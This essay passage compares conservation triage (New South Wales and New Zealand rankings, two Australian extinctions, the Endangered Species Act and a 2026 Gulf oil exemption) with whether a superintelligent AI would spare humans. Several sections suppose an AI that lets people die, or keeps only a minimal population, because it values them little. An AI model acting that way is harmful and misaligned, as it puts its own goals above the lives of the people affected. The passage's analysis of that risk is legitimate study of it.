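| D | 0.9 | 0.3 | $4 million | 0.27 | 0.0675 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | $8 million | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Going down the list, the agency funds A, C and D for $5.5 million and expects to save 1.29 species. The remaining $2.5 million is not enough for B. If the agency funded B first, it would spend its whole budget and expect to save 0.40 of a species.

The agency could still defend choosing B, but only by giving it a weight above about 3.2 (1.29 ÷ 0.40). It would then have to state that the popular animal was worth more than three of the others. An agency without a formula can make the same choice without stating this.

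When Joseph, Maloney and Possingham tried their method on 32 New Zealand projects, the budget covered 16 with equal weights and 11 with weights based on how highly people valued each species. They also found that ranking by value alone, or by extinction risk alone, helped fewer species than taking cost and chance of success into account.

### What New South Wales did

New South Wales adopted the method for Saving our Species, a programme it launched in December 2013. Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A large-scale application of project prioritization*. Several of them worked for the state office in charge, and Maloney and Possingham are co-authors, so they know the programme well but have a stake in its reputation.

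State law required the office to prevent the extinction of every listed species, and 917 were listed by August 2017. But after 12 years under an earlier law, only 10% of threatened species had a recovery plan. A later scheme listed the actions each species needed, but over three years only 15% of species received more than 80% of those actions.

The new ranking covered 368 species: 312 plants, 47 animals and 9 fungi. Officials included a species only if they could name particular sites where managing its threats would secure it. They left out species that nobody knew enough about to plan for, that should be safe without further help, or that range too widely to protect at a few sites. They also left out species with less than 10% of their population in the state, because these were usually common elsewhere or another government was coordinating their care.

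Popular species could also avoid the ranking. The Office of Environment and Heritage's *Saving our Species iconic species strategy consultation draft* (2017) proposed a separate strategy for "iconic" species, citing their social, cultural and economic importance and the community's high expectations. This was politically convenient because ministers did not have to explain why a famous animal had ranked low. It also means the ranking does not show how the state treated iconic species.

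For the species it did rank, the office consulted 262 experts in workshops lasting one to three hours. They designed the smallest project that would give each species a 95% chance of having a viable population in 100 years, and estimated its chance without the project. The project's benefit was the difference between the two. The office suggested starting estimates of 90% for a vulnerable species without help, 30% for an endangered one and 5% for a critically endangered one. The corresponding benefits are 0.05, 0.65 and 0.90, so if two projects cost the same and were equally likely to work, the species in greater danger would rank higher.

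The estimated chance of success is more questionable. For every action in a project, experts judged whether managers could carry it out, whether it would control the threat, and whether the species would respond. The office multiplied all these estimates together. A project with ten actions, each 90% likely to succeed, therefore scores only about 35%, even if it could still succeed after one or two of them failed. The lowest score was about one in 80,000, and probably no expert would have given odds like that if asked directly.

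Project costs over 50 years ranged from about A$17,000 to A$23.5 million. Cheap projects tended to rank high, while neither benefit nor chance of success was significantly related to the final score. The top band of 80 projects included only three animals, compared with the nine or so expected from random assignment. Plants, which got little of the money in Guénard's worldwide data, ranked very well when cost was taken into account.

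The price list may be the most useful thing that the programme produced. Dividing up the running totals that Brazill-Boast and colleagues report gives these figures:

| Position in the ranking | Cost per year | Average per species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | $483,000 | about $4,800 |
| 101 to 200 | $1.34 million | about $13,400 |
| 201 to 300 | $3.12 million | about $31,200 |
| 301 to 368 | $4.88 million | about $71,800 |

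The last 68 species account for half the bill, so a fixed budget would lead an agency to drop them. But the whole list costs just under $10 million a year, or a little over a dollar for each resident of the state. The government then committed $100 million for 2016 to 2021, about twice the cost of the ranked projects, although this also had to pay for the species outside the ranking. The office planned complete projects for more than 300 species between 2017 and 2021. Under the previous programme, 49 species received all their priority actions between 2007 and 2011.

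In one of the few places to adopt explicit triage, most of the ranked species got a plan because the budget grew. The office updated the scores every year but did not automatically cut off a project that fell down the list, since a species may need years to respond and local volunteers are hard to replace.

In August 2024, New South Wales's Auditor-General published an audit of how the state government manages threatened species. According to the Greens' *Threatened species left behind by funding reductions & mismanagement* (2024), the audit found that both the funding and the administration of these programmes were failing to prevent extinctions. The Greens are a political party criticising a government, so their summary may be harsher than the audit. Still, it suggests that a good ranking and a few years of generous funding were not enough.

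### What New Zealand does now

New Zealand has a much longer list and not enough money to cover it. The Department of Conservation counts 1,127 species as threatened and another 3,339 as at risk of becoming so, out of 15,544 assessed. The department's *Managing our biodiversity* puts the number in the most endangered class at around 550 and says that funding covers 10–15% of the species and ecosystems the department is responsible for.

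In its 2017 draft strategy, *Call to action to save threatened species*, the department proposed to increase the number of species it managed from roughly 360 to 500 by 2025 and 600 by 2030. It also reported that 22 threatened kinds of bird were doing better than in 2012, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the ranking was responsible. The strategy promised to increase the populations of 150 priority species. To draw up a priority list, the department's specialists chose from threatened species it already managed, selecting those that were most endangered and best represented the variety of the whole group. They preferred criteria for which they already had data. A species that nobody had studied or managed therefore had little chance of being listed.

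The department has since moved away from ranking species one at a time. It already ranked sites by their condition, the potential gains from managing them and the cost of doing so, while trying to cover as many kinds of ecosystem as possible. In 2017 it combined this ranking with one for threatened species, as *The process for setting priorities* explains. It now plans and costs all its work through a system called BioInvest, which it says it needs "because we can't afford to do everything".

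Popularity still affects some of the funding, but indirectly, through the places tourists visit. Scoop's *$22 Million To Enhance Wildlife Visitor Experiences* reports that spending from a levy on foreign visitors would go first to highly threatened species in national parks and other places with many tourists. The beneficiaries for 2025/26 include several birds, but also the Canterbury knobbled weevil, a giant wētā (a large flightless insect), three skinks and a number of small plants.

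### Whether this is triage

Conservationists disagree about what to call these rankings. Bottrill, Joseph and colleagues (2008) argue in *Is conservation triage just smart decision making?* that triage is simply the efficient allocation of conservation resources, and that managers practise it all the time without admitting it. They complain that critics have mistaken it for a way of deciding which species to abandon.

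In *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage*, David Wiedenfeld and his co-authors define triage more narrowly, as sorting species into those that will be fine without help, those with good prospects if helped, and those with no prospects, and then denying help to the last group. They accept that agencies must decide what to do first, but they object to leaving any species out altogether. They argue that a formula does this implicitly whenever a project is too expensive.

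Some of this argument is about a word, since both groups would accept a list of which species to help this year and which to help next year. They disagree in substance about whether there will be money next year and whether it could still help the species left until then.

Wiedenfeld and colleagues collect cases of species that recovered from very small populations. The Española giant tortoise was down to 15 animals in 1974 and now numbers well over 1,500. The Lord Howe Island stick insect, once thought extinct for 80 years, went from 24 wild insects to more than 14,500 bred in captivity. The tree *Ramosmania rodriguesii* recovered from a single plant to several hundred. These cases are good evidence against writing off a species because few individuals remain, but weaker evidence about the odds of recovery, because a collection of recoveries leaves out the small populations that vanished.

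Low expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Some of the same researchers report that donors and officials have told them privately that they would not fund the vaquita (a small porpoise), the saola (a rare forest ox) or two kinds of rhinoceros, because they believed these animals could not recover. In the formula, this amounts to setting *S* to zero. If nobody funds a rescue, that judgment is never tested.

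Wiedenfeld and colleagues argue that conservation funding is not fixed. New funds and charities have brought in donors who were not giving to conservation before, and protecting one species' habitat usually helps other species that live there. They cite an estimate that conserving species adequately would cost $76.1 billion a year, which is less than 0.1% of the world economy in 2018.

Bottrill's group had already answered an earlier version of this objection in *Finite conservation funds mean triage is unavoidable* (2009). They say that critics had confused how to allocate the money available now with how much society should spend. A formula helps with the allocation, while the total depends on values and politics, and conservationists can work on both.

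Buckley (2016), in *Triage Approaches Send Adverse Political Signals for Conservation*, argues that triage makes it easier for companies to justify causing extinctions. At present, he says, a company whose project would wipe out a species has to treat this as a serious obstacle, because the law and the public regard every extinction as a loss. Once respected conservationists agree that some extinctions are acceptable, the company can ask why its own case should be different. He recalls a mining representative suggesting, during consultations on Australian policy, that a tenth of the country's species could go extinct in the interests of mineral production. Buckley thinks the harm from encouraging such people far outweighs anything gained by spending the current budget more efficiently.

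He gives no measurement of that harm, and the evidence from the two governments is mixed. New South Wales increased its spending after adopting the method, which Brazill-Boast and colleagues take as a sign that politicians like to fund something with clear priorities. In New Zealand, the conservation minister Tama Potaka said in June 2024 that the country should be "practical" about which species to save, which is close to what Buckley feared. But the department was also facing a 7% savings target, and a minister under that pressure could argue for cuts without a ranking system. Rawlence and Monks appealed to the ranking system when they attacked his remarks, telling him that he didn't need to imagine what saving species would cost because his department had been working it out for more than a decade.

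Wilson and Law (2016) stress in *Ethics of Conservation Triage* that a formula can't settle what the agency should try to achieve. The agency could maximise the number of species saved, favour the worst off, or treat every species as having an equal claim. Wiedenfeld and colleagues want zero extinctions to be an explicit goal from the start. An agency with that goal would look for the cheapest way to save every species and then have to find the money, whereas an agency that maximises within a budget stops when the money runs out.

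### When the budget is a billion times the cost

The formula can also describe an AI deciding whether to keep people alive. In the invented example, the agency needed $13.5 million to fund all four species, including the popular animal. With that much money, the ranking would not matter. An agency with a billion times what a project costs could fund any project with a score above zero. A high cost or a low chance of success could still make a score small, but neither would leave a species without help.

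Only a *W* of zero would do that. If humans facing a superintelligence would all die without its help, the benefit of saving them is close to 1. The chance of success is also close to 1 if the AI is competent. Whether people live would then depend on whether *W* is above zero.

This is too generous to the argument for survival, because it assumes that the money has no other use. New South Wales set its funds aside for threatened species, and officials could not spend the remainder on roads. An AI would have no such fund unless it chose to create one. It would compare keeping people alive with everything else it might do with the same matter and energy. If *V* is what it could gain by using one unit of resources elsewhere, it spares people when

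*W* × *B* × *S* > *V* × *C*

With *B* and *S* equal to 1, this is the earlier inequality between what survival is worth and what it costs.

How much the AI's wealth helps depends on how *V* changes as the AI gets richer. Suppose keeping people alive takes one unit of resources. If every unit is worth the same to the AI, people live only if it values their survival at more than one unit. This is true whether the AI has ten units or a billion, because it always has an equally good use for the next one.

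But suppose the AI values each doubling of its resources equally. With ten units, giving up one would lose it about 15% of the value of a doubling. With a billion units, it would lose only about 1.4 billionths of that value, so almost any concern for people would be enough to make it give one up. The argument for survival relies on diminishing returns like these, or on the kind of concern Greenblatt described, which grows with wealth.

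Those who expect an AI to spare people can take some comfort from the two governments' lists. Many species rank low because they are expensive to save, so a low rank is little evidence of whether anyone cares about them. Wiedenfeld and colleagues cite an estimate that saving all species adequately would take roughly a thousandth of the world economy. That is nearly a million times the share that Christiano thinks a superintelligence would need to give up for humans. An unfunded species is therefore not always a sign of what an AI would do to people, since the agency responsible might have saved it with a bigger budget.

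They should be less comfortable with what the weight measures. Weitzman's *D* is higher when more would be lost with a species, and an AI that had stored human genomes, books and brain scans might conclude that very little would be lost with humanity. The New South Wales formula values a species having a viable population, and the experts deliberately chose the fewest sites that would achieve this. Animals living elsewhere added nothing to the score. Buckley objects that this is triage of populations, which lets an agency give up on some members of a species while reporting that the species is secure. An AI with plenty of resources would not need to economise like this, but if it valued only humanity's continued existence, it would have no reason to keep more people than that required.

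Those who expect an AI to let people die can also reply that a budget is a choice. Officials in New South Wales could truthfully say that they had run out of money, but the state had not. For years it left species without help when securing hundreds of them would have cost each resident about a dollar a year. By Bottrill's own account, how much to spend is a question of values, and a superintelligence's decision would depend almost entirely on that question. Greater wealth doesn't reliably lead to more spending either. Carbon Pulse's *Public funding dominates New Zealand biodiversity finance* (2026) reports that the country's biodiversity funding has fallen even though its economy has grown. One country's budget is weak evidence for a general rule, and governments cut spending for many reasons. A better test would be a species that needed very little, in a country that could easily afford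 it, with officials who knew that time was short.

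## Two cheap rescues that Australia did not make in time

Australia lost two mammals in similar circumstances. One was a bat, last detected in 2009, and the other was a rodent that a fisherman last saw that year. Each lived on a single island, and scientists had known for years that both were declining.

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that humans and their organisations "basically never do a good job" on very small, cheap priorities that differ from whatever else they are doing. He partly blames transaction costs, such as the effort of noticing a task, agreeing to it and finding somebody to do it. If he is right, Australia may have lost both animals even though it valued them at more than a rescue would have cost. An AI that valued humanity could fail to save it for the same reason.

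### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat that weighed about 3.5 grams and lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. The federal government manages the island, and nearly two-thirds of it is national park. The bat was still common in 1984. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) and an Australian Government file of committee papers describe what happened next.

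| Date | State of the bat | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Present at 31% of 42 sites | |
| 1998 | Fewer bats, retreating westward | |
| 2001–2004 | Still declining | Listed it as endangered, then adopted a recovery plan |
| 2005 | Down about 75% in ten years, with extinction projected by 2008 | Gave researchers A$100,000 to look for the cause |
| 2006 | Gone from over 80% of its former range | Listed it as critically endangered |
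| 2007 | 500 to 1,000 left | Asked a zoo and a wildlife park about captive breeding |
| May 2008 | Still declining | Commissioned a report on captive breeding |
| January 2009 | Probably fewer than 20 left | Received the report, which urged them to catch the bats at once |
| February 2009 | | Ordered a trial on a different bat |
| 1 July 2009 | | Approved the capture |
| 26 August 2009 | Last call recorded | |

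Martin and colleagues date the first proposal for captive breeding to 2006, which makes the delay at least three years. *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings* (Woinarski, Garnett and colleagues, 2017) dates the researchers' appeal to 2008. The minutes of the Threatened Species Scientific Committee, which advises the environment minister, suggest an account between these two. In September 2006 the committee named captive breeding among the radical measures that might become necessary, but it wanted money spent first on finding or stopping the cause of the decline.

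At a teleconference on 3 February 2009, the committee concluded that extinction in the wild was almost inevitable. It recommended practising for three months on a related mainland bat before deciding whether to catch the pipistrelles. Members worried that there were too few pipistrelles left to found a colony and that nobody knew enough about keeping them. Some thought the money would do more good if spent on the island's wildlife in general. The minister, Peter Garrett, accepted the advice on 16 February, citing "unacceptably high risks" in starting at once.

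Lindy Lumsden, the bat's principal researcher, had co-written the January report, which predicted extinction by June unless somebody caught the remaining bats immediately. A three-month trial could not have finished before mid-May. The trial may also have been unnecessary. Garrett said the committee knew of no captive breeding programme for microbats, the group that includes pipistrelles. But Martin and colleagues, who include Lumsden, point out that people had known for 40 years how to keep pipistrelles. A zoo specialist also told the minister's expert group that Australians had bred four species of insect-eating bat to the third generation. The doubts had some basis, since another scientist had struggled to hand-feed the Christmas Island bats in the 1980s.

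Still, the bats seem to have had little to lose. If they were almost certain to die out in the wild, a failed capture would have brought their extinction forward by a few months. The government was risking money and perhaps some embarrassment.

On 28 June the expert group recommended capturing the bats, and the government agreed three days later. By August the searchers could find only one bat. The man who recorded its last call recalled watching through night-vision goggles as it flew towards the trap, changed direction and went over the net (The Wilderness Society, 2018).

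The January report put the cost of a ten-year breeding programme at A$4.9 million. The annual cost was A$490,000, or a little over two cents for each Australian, but that was a lot for one species. The government had spent about A$470,000 on the bat in the previous five years, so annual spending would have risen fivefold. The most expensive group in the New South Wales ranking averaged only A$71,800 per species.

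The cost was also large by the standards of the argument about AI. Australia's economy was then worth roughly A$1.25 trillion a year, so the programme would have taken about 0.4 millionths of it, some 400 times the billionth of its resources that a superintelligence might need to spend on humans. An agent could reasonably refuse to spend the larger share and still be willing to spend the smaller one.

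### The Bramble Cay melomys

The second animal, the Bramble Cay melomys, would have been cheaper to help. It was a rodent that lived on one sand island between Australia and New Guinea. The island covers about four or five hectares and rises no more than three metres above the sea. Visitors saw several hundred melomys in 1978. A survey in 1998 caught 42 and estimated the population at 93, and surveys using the same method caught 10 in 2002 and 12 in 2004. Nobody monitored the population again until Waller visited in 2011, according to her *Surveys of small and medium sized mammals in northern Queensland* (2019).

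The animal had an official plan by then. Latch's *Recovery Plan for the Bramble Cay Melomys* (2008) proposed spending A$258,000 over five years, mostly on monitoring, surveys and research. The annual population check would have cost A$6,000. Latch thought climate change was unlikely to have a major effect on the animal's survival during those five years.

The plan didn't propose a captive colony, so it gave no price for one. Woinarski and colleagues report that Queensland's environment department, or one or two people in it, disliked captive breeding and would not accept any plan that included it. The federal environment minister approves recovery plans, so the federal government had the final say, but it gave in to Queensland. Woinarski's group also blames the scientific committee that endorsed the plan. According to a report on the Save the Bilby Fund website, Woinarski was a member of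 that committee.

Nobody carried out even this modest plan. In 2013 the federal government's main environmental grant programme turned down an application to fund the first substantial project to study and conserve the melomys. By then the animal had probably gone. A fisherman who visited the island every year last saw melomys in 2009, when he found one or two under a pile of sticks and a dug-out canoe. Waller's team found none in 2011 or on a second visit in March 2014. Storms had probably washed seawater over the island, and its plant cover had shrunk from 2.16 hectares in 2004 to 0.065.

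Officials now supported a rescue, and the federal department promptly approved permits for a third survey. The survey team set out in August 2014 to catch any survivors for a captive colony on the mainland, but found none. Waller thinks somebody should have collected animals between 2002 and 2009, and that the attempt came about five years too late. Australia officially recognised the extinction in February 2019, according to an update to Howard (2016).

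### A rescue that began within a day

The case of the orange-bellied parrot shows that Australian conservationists could move quickly. In March 2010 the recovery team concluded that the parrot would die out in the wild within three to five years. The team decided to strengthen the captive population and within a day had started work, which included catching two young birds. Three weeks later it had a written plan, which state ministers endorsed. The federal government added resources, and the team caught another 21 young birds the following season.

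Martin and colleagues give much of the credit to the recovery team. Formed in 1983, it brought together officials, scientists and volunteers, so ministers could trust its advice and would have faced public complaints for ignoring it. The pipistrelle had no recovery team. The people who knew most about the bat had to wait for senior officials, in what Martin's group calls an "accountability vacuum".

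The parrot was also an easier case. Zoos and other breeders had kept it since 1986 and held about 170 birds by 2009, so the team was adding to an existing colony, while officials would have had to start a bat colony from nothing. This fits Greenblatt's caveat about small tasks that differ from what an organisation already does.

The parrot's bright colours may also have helped. Martin and colleagues compare four species and admit that the two survivors, the parrot and the California condor, are relatively charismatic. The other two, the pipistrelle and the po'ouli (a Hawaiian songbird), were small island animals. We can't tell from four cases whether leadership or appeal made the difference, and an appealing animal probably attracts good leaders more easily.

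### How a species worth saving can still be lost

Greenblatt's caveat adds a term to the inequality. If *t* is the cost of noticing a problem, deciding what to do and arranging for somebody to do it, the agent acts only when

*w* > *c* + *t*

A species whose *w* falls between *c* and *c* + *t* dies out even though the agent values it at more than the cost of the rescue. When the rescue is cheap, *t* may be most of *c* + *t*. For example, a trapping trip might cost A$6,000, and the officials' time needed to approve it might cost far more.

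Woinarski and colleagues investigated the causes of recent extinctions much as a coroner would investigate a death. They found several reasons for *t* to be high. Australia's main environmental law did not commit the government to preventing extinctions or make it an offence to let one happen. The minister approved recovery plans, but the law didn't require anybody to carry them out, and the plans were vague about who should do what. A single official could also block action. In 2006, an expert in the environment department tried to nominate the Christmas Island forest skink, a lizard, for the threatened list, but a superior told the expert not to. The government listed the skink in January 2014, four months before the last known one died.

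Monitoring also took the place of action. Researchers tracked the pipistrelle's decline very precisely, but nobody had set a population level at which the government would have to step in. Officials could respond to each bad result by paying for more research. Martin and colleagues say the government could have started captive breeding in 2006, kept working on the threats, openly given up on the bat to save other species, or put off deciding. They think giving up might have been defensible, but the government seems to have drifted into putting off the decision.

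The delay made a rescue less likely to work. Officials were reluctant to begin while the chance of success was uncertain, and the trial on the mainland bat was supposed to improve that chance. Meanwhile the number of pipistrelles fell from at least 500 to one, so breeding them was no longer possible, no matter what officials learned from the trial.

Woinarski and colleagues think all three extinctions were probably preventable, but they are not sure the bat could still have been saved in 2009.

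Some things improved afterwards. Park staff took two other Christmas Island lizard species into captivity before they died out in the wild, and both were breeding by the time Woinarski's group wrote. In June 2014, according to Flakus (2014), the director of national parks asked for an exemption from parts of the environmental law to start a captive programme for the island's flying fox. In 2015, the government's first threatened species strategy committed it to trying to prevent extinctions.

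The inquiries were slower. Woinarski's group found that nobody had held a formal inquiry into any of the three losses. The Senate opened a general inquiry into animal extinctions in 2018. Its interim report the next year called for new environmental laws and an independent regulator, according to the Australian Conservation Foundation's *Saving our endangered species requires new nature laws and a national EPA*. The inquiry then ran through two more parliaments. The Australian Senate's *Australia's faunal extinction crisis* (2022) and its later page on *Australia's extinction crisis* list seven extensions of the deadline between July 2019 and November 2023.

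### Whether an AI would get round to it

Greenblatt thinks that AIs running a massive industrial expansion might handle tiny priorities better than people do. He doesn't say why, but one reason may be that the expansion would be the main danger to humans. An AI planning what to build on Earth would already have to deal with the places where people live. Sparing those people would be a change to work under way, more like adding birds to the parrot colony than starting one for the bat. Greenblatt also expects training to select against most obvious kinds of irrationality. He is less sure that very capable agents reliably do specific things that hardly matter to them, but he thinks it unlikely that an AI would want to keep people alive and never do it.

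Much of what went wrong in Australia came from limited attention and knowledge. A superintelligence would not overlook an island for seven years, and it could probably work out a small bat's diet. Its *t* would be a negligible share of its resources. Divided responsibility might still be a problem if many AIs shared power and each left the care of humans to the others.

In February 2009, the committee and the minister knew roughly how many bats were left, what a rescue would cost and how soon they had to act, so inattention doesn't explain their decision. They waited because they had other uses for the money and were afraid of failing. A more intelligent agent that cared as little about the bat might have waited too.

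The A$6,000 check on the melomys is harder to classify. Officials may have overlooked it, or they may have decided that a rodent was not worth the trip. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because people who cared more would have gone to the trouble, as the parrot's supporters did for decades. Transaction costs most easily prevent action when concern is weak, and the argument for human survival relies only on weak concern. An AI with a negligible *t* might still act on weak concern, but only if it were strong enough for the AI to consider the question.

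Two scientific societies wrote to the environment minister on the pipistrelle's behalf in 2005, when there were still hundreds of bats to catch. He replied that research into the cause of the decline would begin that December. People could ask an AI to spare them, but the pipistrelle's case suggests that asking might not be enough.

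## The Endangered Species Act and the 2026 Gulf oil exemption

Australian law did not require anyone to save the pipistrelle, but American law has imposed that kind of duty since 1973, when Congress passed the Endangered Species Act almost unanimously. The Act is one of the strongest commitments any country has made to other species, and the United States has mostly kept it. But on 31 March 2026, six officials exempted the entire offshore oil and gas industry in the Gulf of Mexico from the Act, although government biologists had concluded that the industry was likely to jeopardise a whale species with about 50 members left.

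### What the Act requires

Section 7 of the Act requires a federal agency to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most sea creatures, the National Marine Fisheries Service before it builds, funds or licenses anything that may affect a listed species. The agency must ensure that its action is "not likely to jeopardize the continued existence" of the species (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026, *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*). The service it consults sets out its findings in a biological opinion. If the service expects the project to jeopardize the species, it looks for changes that would prevent this.

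Another part of the Act forbids anyone to "take" a protected animal, which includes harassing, harming, capturing or killing it. Even a careful project may kill a few animals by accident, so a biological opinion usually comes with a statement that permits limited harm on certain conditions. A company that operates without that statement risks civil and criminal penalties. Animals can't sue, but the Act lets citizens go to court to enforce it.

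Section 7 originally did not let federal agencies weigh a species against the cost of saving it. Congress tried to keep the inequality's *c* out of the decision, so that a species would be protected however little anyone valued it.

The Act's results have been good. In *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, Bittel (2026) counts 32 extinctions among the roughly 1,700 species listed since 1973, and some of those species had probably died out before the government listed them. In 2019, Noah Greenwald and colleagues at the Center for Biological Diversity, a group that often sues under the Act, estimated that it had prevented about 291 extinctions. The estimate is rough because they had to assume how quickly endangered species die out without protection, but preventing even a third as many extinctions would be a considerable achievement.

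The Act has also obstructed projects less often than its reputation suggests. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li of Defenders of Wildlife, another advocacy group, examined 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between 2008 and 2015. They found that the service had not stopped or extensively altered any project by finding that it would jeopardize a species. It is easy to keep a promise that requires so little sacrifice, so the rare cases that require a lot are better evidence of how firm the promise is.

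### The fish and the dam

The first such case began just before the Act passed. In August 1973 the biologist David Etnier found the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power and development agency, was building the Tellico Dam downstream, which would flood the shallow, fast-flowing water where the fish lived. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed it as endangered in 1975. A law student named Hiram Hill and others then sued to stop the dam.

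By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the TVA had nearly finished the dam and spent more than $100 million on it. Congress had kept funding it even after learning about the fish. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Court still ruled for the snail darter, six to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost", and that judges had no authority to decide that the fish was worth less than the dam. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought the result absurd and predicted that Congress would change the law.

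Congress did so within five months. It created the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior federal officials and a representative of the affected state, and gave it the power to exempt a project even if a species might die out as a result. Critics nicknamed it the "God Squad". At least five members must vote for an exemption. They must ordinarily find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course of action that would conserve the species, and that it is in the public interest. They make these findings after a formal hearing and a report.

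In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, said that the dam was 95% complete and that finishing it still would not pay. The dam's supporters in Congress then added a clause to a spending bill, ordering the TVA to finish the project regardless of the Act or any other law. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill in September, and the TVA closed the dam's gates in November.

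This case is awkward for the argument that the powerful spare weaker beings when doing so costs little. If Schultze was right, abandoning the dam would have saved public money, so *c* was below zero and any concern for the fish should have been enough to save it. But the people who pushed the dam through had a different calculation, because their region would get the lake and the land around it while taxpayers everywhere shared the bill. A group of AIs with separate interests might make the same mistake, though an AI with a single set of goals would not.

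The snail darter survived anyway. Biologists had moved some to another river, and Etnier and others later found more in several streams. The Fish and Wildlife Service took it off the endangered list in 2022.

In January 2025 Thomas Near of Yale University and his colleagues reported in *Current Biology* that the snail darter had never been a separate species. After comparing its genes and anatomy with those of related fish, they classified it as a stargazing darter, a species that also lives west of the Mississippi. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who had argued for the fish in the Supreme Court, rejected this conclusion. If Near's team is right, the dam threatened a population of stargazing darters rather than a whole species. The 1973 Act could cover populations too, so the finding does not show that the Court was wrong to apply it. The finding also illustrates how much a group's claim to protection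 can depend on how the powerful classify it.

### A whale in an oil field

The Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf of Mexico. Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026), in *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*, give an estimate of 51 survivors and list ship strikes and noise from oil and gas operations among the threats. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill reduced the species' population by about a fifth, according to *Court Orders Government to Protect Rare Gulf Whales* by Earthjustice, a law firm that represents environmental groups.

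In a 2020 opinion, the National Marine Fisheries Service found that the Gulf's oil and gas programme would jeopardise the whale, and prescribed changes to prevent this. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the changes were too weak. In August 2024 a federal court in Maryland agreed. It found, among other faults, that the service had underestimated the risk of large spills and had relied on whale numbers from before Deepwater Horizon. The court cancelled the opinion but delayed its order for several months while the service wrote a replacement, because cancelling it immediately would have left the whole industry without legal protection under the Endangered Species Act.

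Oil companies were also suing. In 2023 the government offered 73 million acres of the Gulf for drilling and planned to set aside six million for the whale. The companies persuaded a Louisiana court to remove that protection, as Earthjustice's *Fossil Fuel-Friendly Ruling Endangers the Last Gulf of Mexico Whales* recounts.

In May 2025 the service issued the replacement opinion, which again found that drilling would probably jeopardise the whale. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil, gas industry secures Endangered Species Act exemption in Gulf of Mexico* describes the measures it required, such as vessel speed limits and monitoring. Opponents filed two lawsuits within hours. Environmental groups sued in Maryland, arguing that the opinion did not protect the whale enough. In the other case, a Louisiana judge ruled in January 2026 that parts of the opinion were overly protective.

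### The vote of 31 March 2026

Two months later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, bypassed the courts by invoking a clause of the Act that nobody had used before. It requires the committee to exempt any agency action if the defence secretary finds this "necessary for reasons of national security" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). Hegseth sent his finding to Doug Burgum, the interior secretary and the committee's chairman, on 13 March. The government publicly disclosed the national-security ground only when it had to answer a lawsuit less than a week before the meeting.

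All six members voted for the exemption. They said the clause left them no discretion to vote otherwise.

The order that the Endangered Species Committee (2026) issued took effect at once, with these terms:

- It covers all oil and gas exploration, development and production under the federal offshore programme in the Gulf, for as long as those activities last.
- Agencies no longer have to consult the wildlife services about them or avoid jeopardising a species, and harm to protected animals no longer breaches the Act.
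- The protective measures described in the earlier opinions "shall continue to be implemented".
- The usual tests for an exemption do not apply, because the national security clause overrides the rest of the Act.
- Anyone who wants to challenge the order must go to a federal appeals court in one of two southern circuits.

The third of these terms is hard to reconcile with the second. Harvard EELP's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* points out that if drilling is exempt from the duties that produced the whale measures, it is unclear whether anyone could use the Act to enforce them. The Marine Mammal Protection Act still protects the whale, though, and Noe and colleagues note that that law contains no comparable way to exempt a whole industry.

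The 2026 exemption was the third under the Act, although Legal Newsline called it the first in the Act's history and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump’s Cabinet Condemns Rice’s Whale to Extinction* (2026) called it "the first such exemption". *Trump's Endangered Species Committee exempts oil and gas drilling in the Gulf* (Brown, 2026) lists the earlier two, which were for a Wyoming dam that affected whooping cranes in 1979 and for logging in the habitat of the northern spotted owl in 1992. The applicant later withdrew the 1992 request. Both exemptions concerned particular projects and followed detailed hearings. The 2026 decision was the first on national security grounds and by far the broadest.

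### What the whale was said to cost

Hegseth's 103-paragraph finding (Department of War, 2026) is mostly about lawsuits. The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth argued that if a court cancelled the 2025 opinion, agencies could not approve new work and existing approvals would come into doubt. The Gulf produces about two million barrels of oil a day, 15% of the country's crude, and he cited government estimates that losing this output would raise petrol prices in 2027 by 16–21%. Imports and emergency reserves could replace less than a third of the oil. Seven Gulf refineries supply fuel for 85 military bases. Higher prices would also enrich Russia, as well as Iran, with which the United States was then at war.

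His argument about the courts had some merit. One judge had found the protections too weak and another too strong, so the agencies could not be sure any opinion would survive. He also thought the lawsuits tied up officials and discouraged investment even when nobody won them. He saw no need to wait to see whether a court would stop production.

Critics reply that the danger was imaginary. Earthjustice's *Gulf Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration* says that the government had never refused a Gulf oil and gas permit because of the Act, and that drillers had recently told a court the existing protections were not disrupting their work. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, added that companies already had permits for sites they had not drilled, and that new sites would probably take longer to develop than the war would last.

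At $80 a barrel, two million barrels a day are worth about $58 billion a year, or nearly 0.2% of an American economy of about $31 trillion. That share is close to two million times the billionth of its resources that a superintelligence might have to give up to spare humans. The true loss would differ, since the oil would still be in the ground but everyone would pay more for fuel in the meantime. If Americans valued the whale at a millionth of their income, they would spend $31 million a year on it and still give it up to keep the Gulf's oil. If Hegseth's figure is right, the exemption is no evidence against the argument that a superintelligence would spare people, because protecting the whale would have cost a far larger share of resources than that argument assumes.

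But Hegseth was estimating the cost of a complete shutdown. His finding contains no separate figure for the speed limits and monitoring, which were what the whale needed from the industry. Some operators found these measures onerous, according to Noe and colleagues, but the committee ordered that the measures continue, and Hegseth gave this as a reason to think the exemption would not materially increase the risk to wildlife. If he was right, the government was willing to accept the burden of protecting the whale but not to let judges decide whether the protection was good enough.

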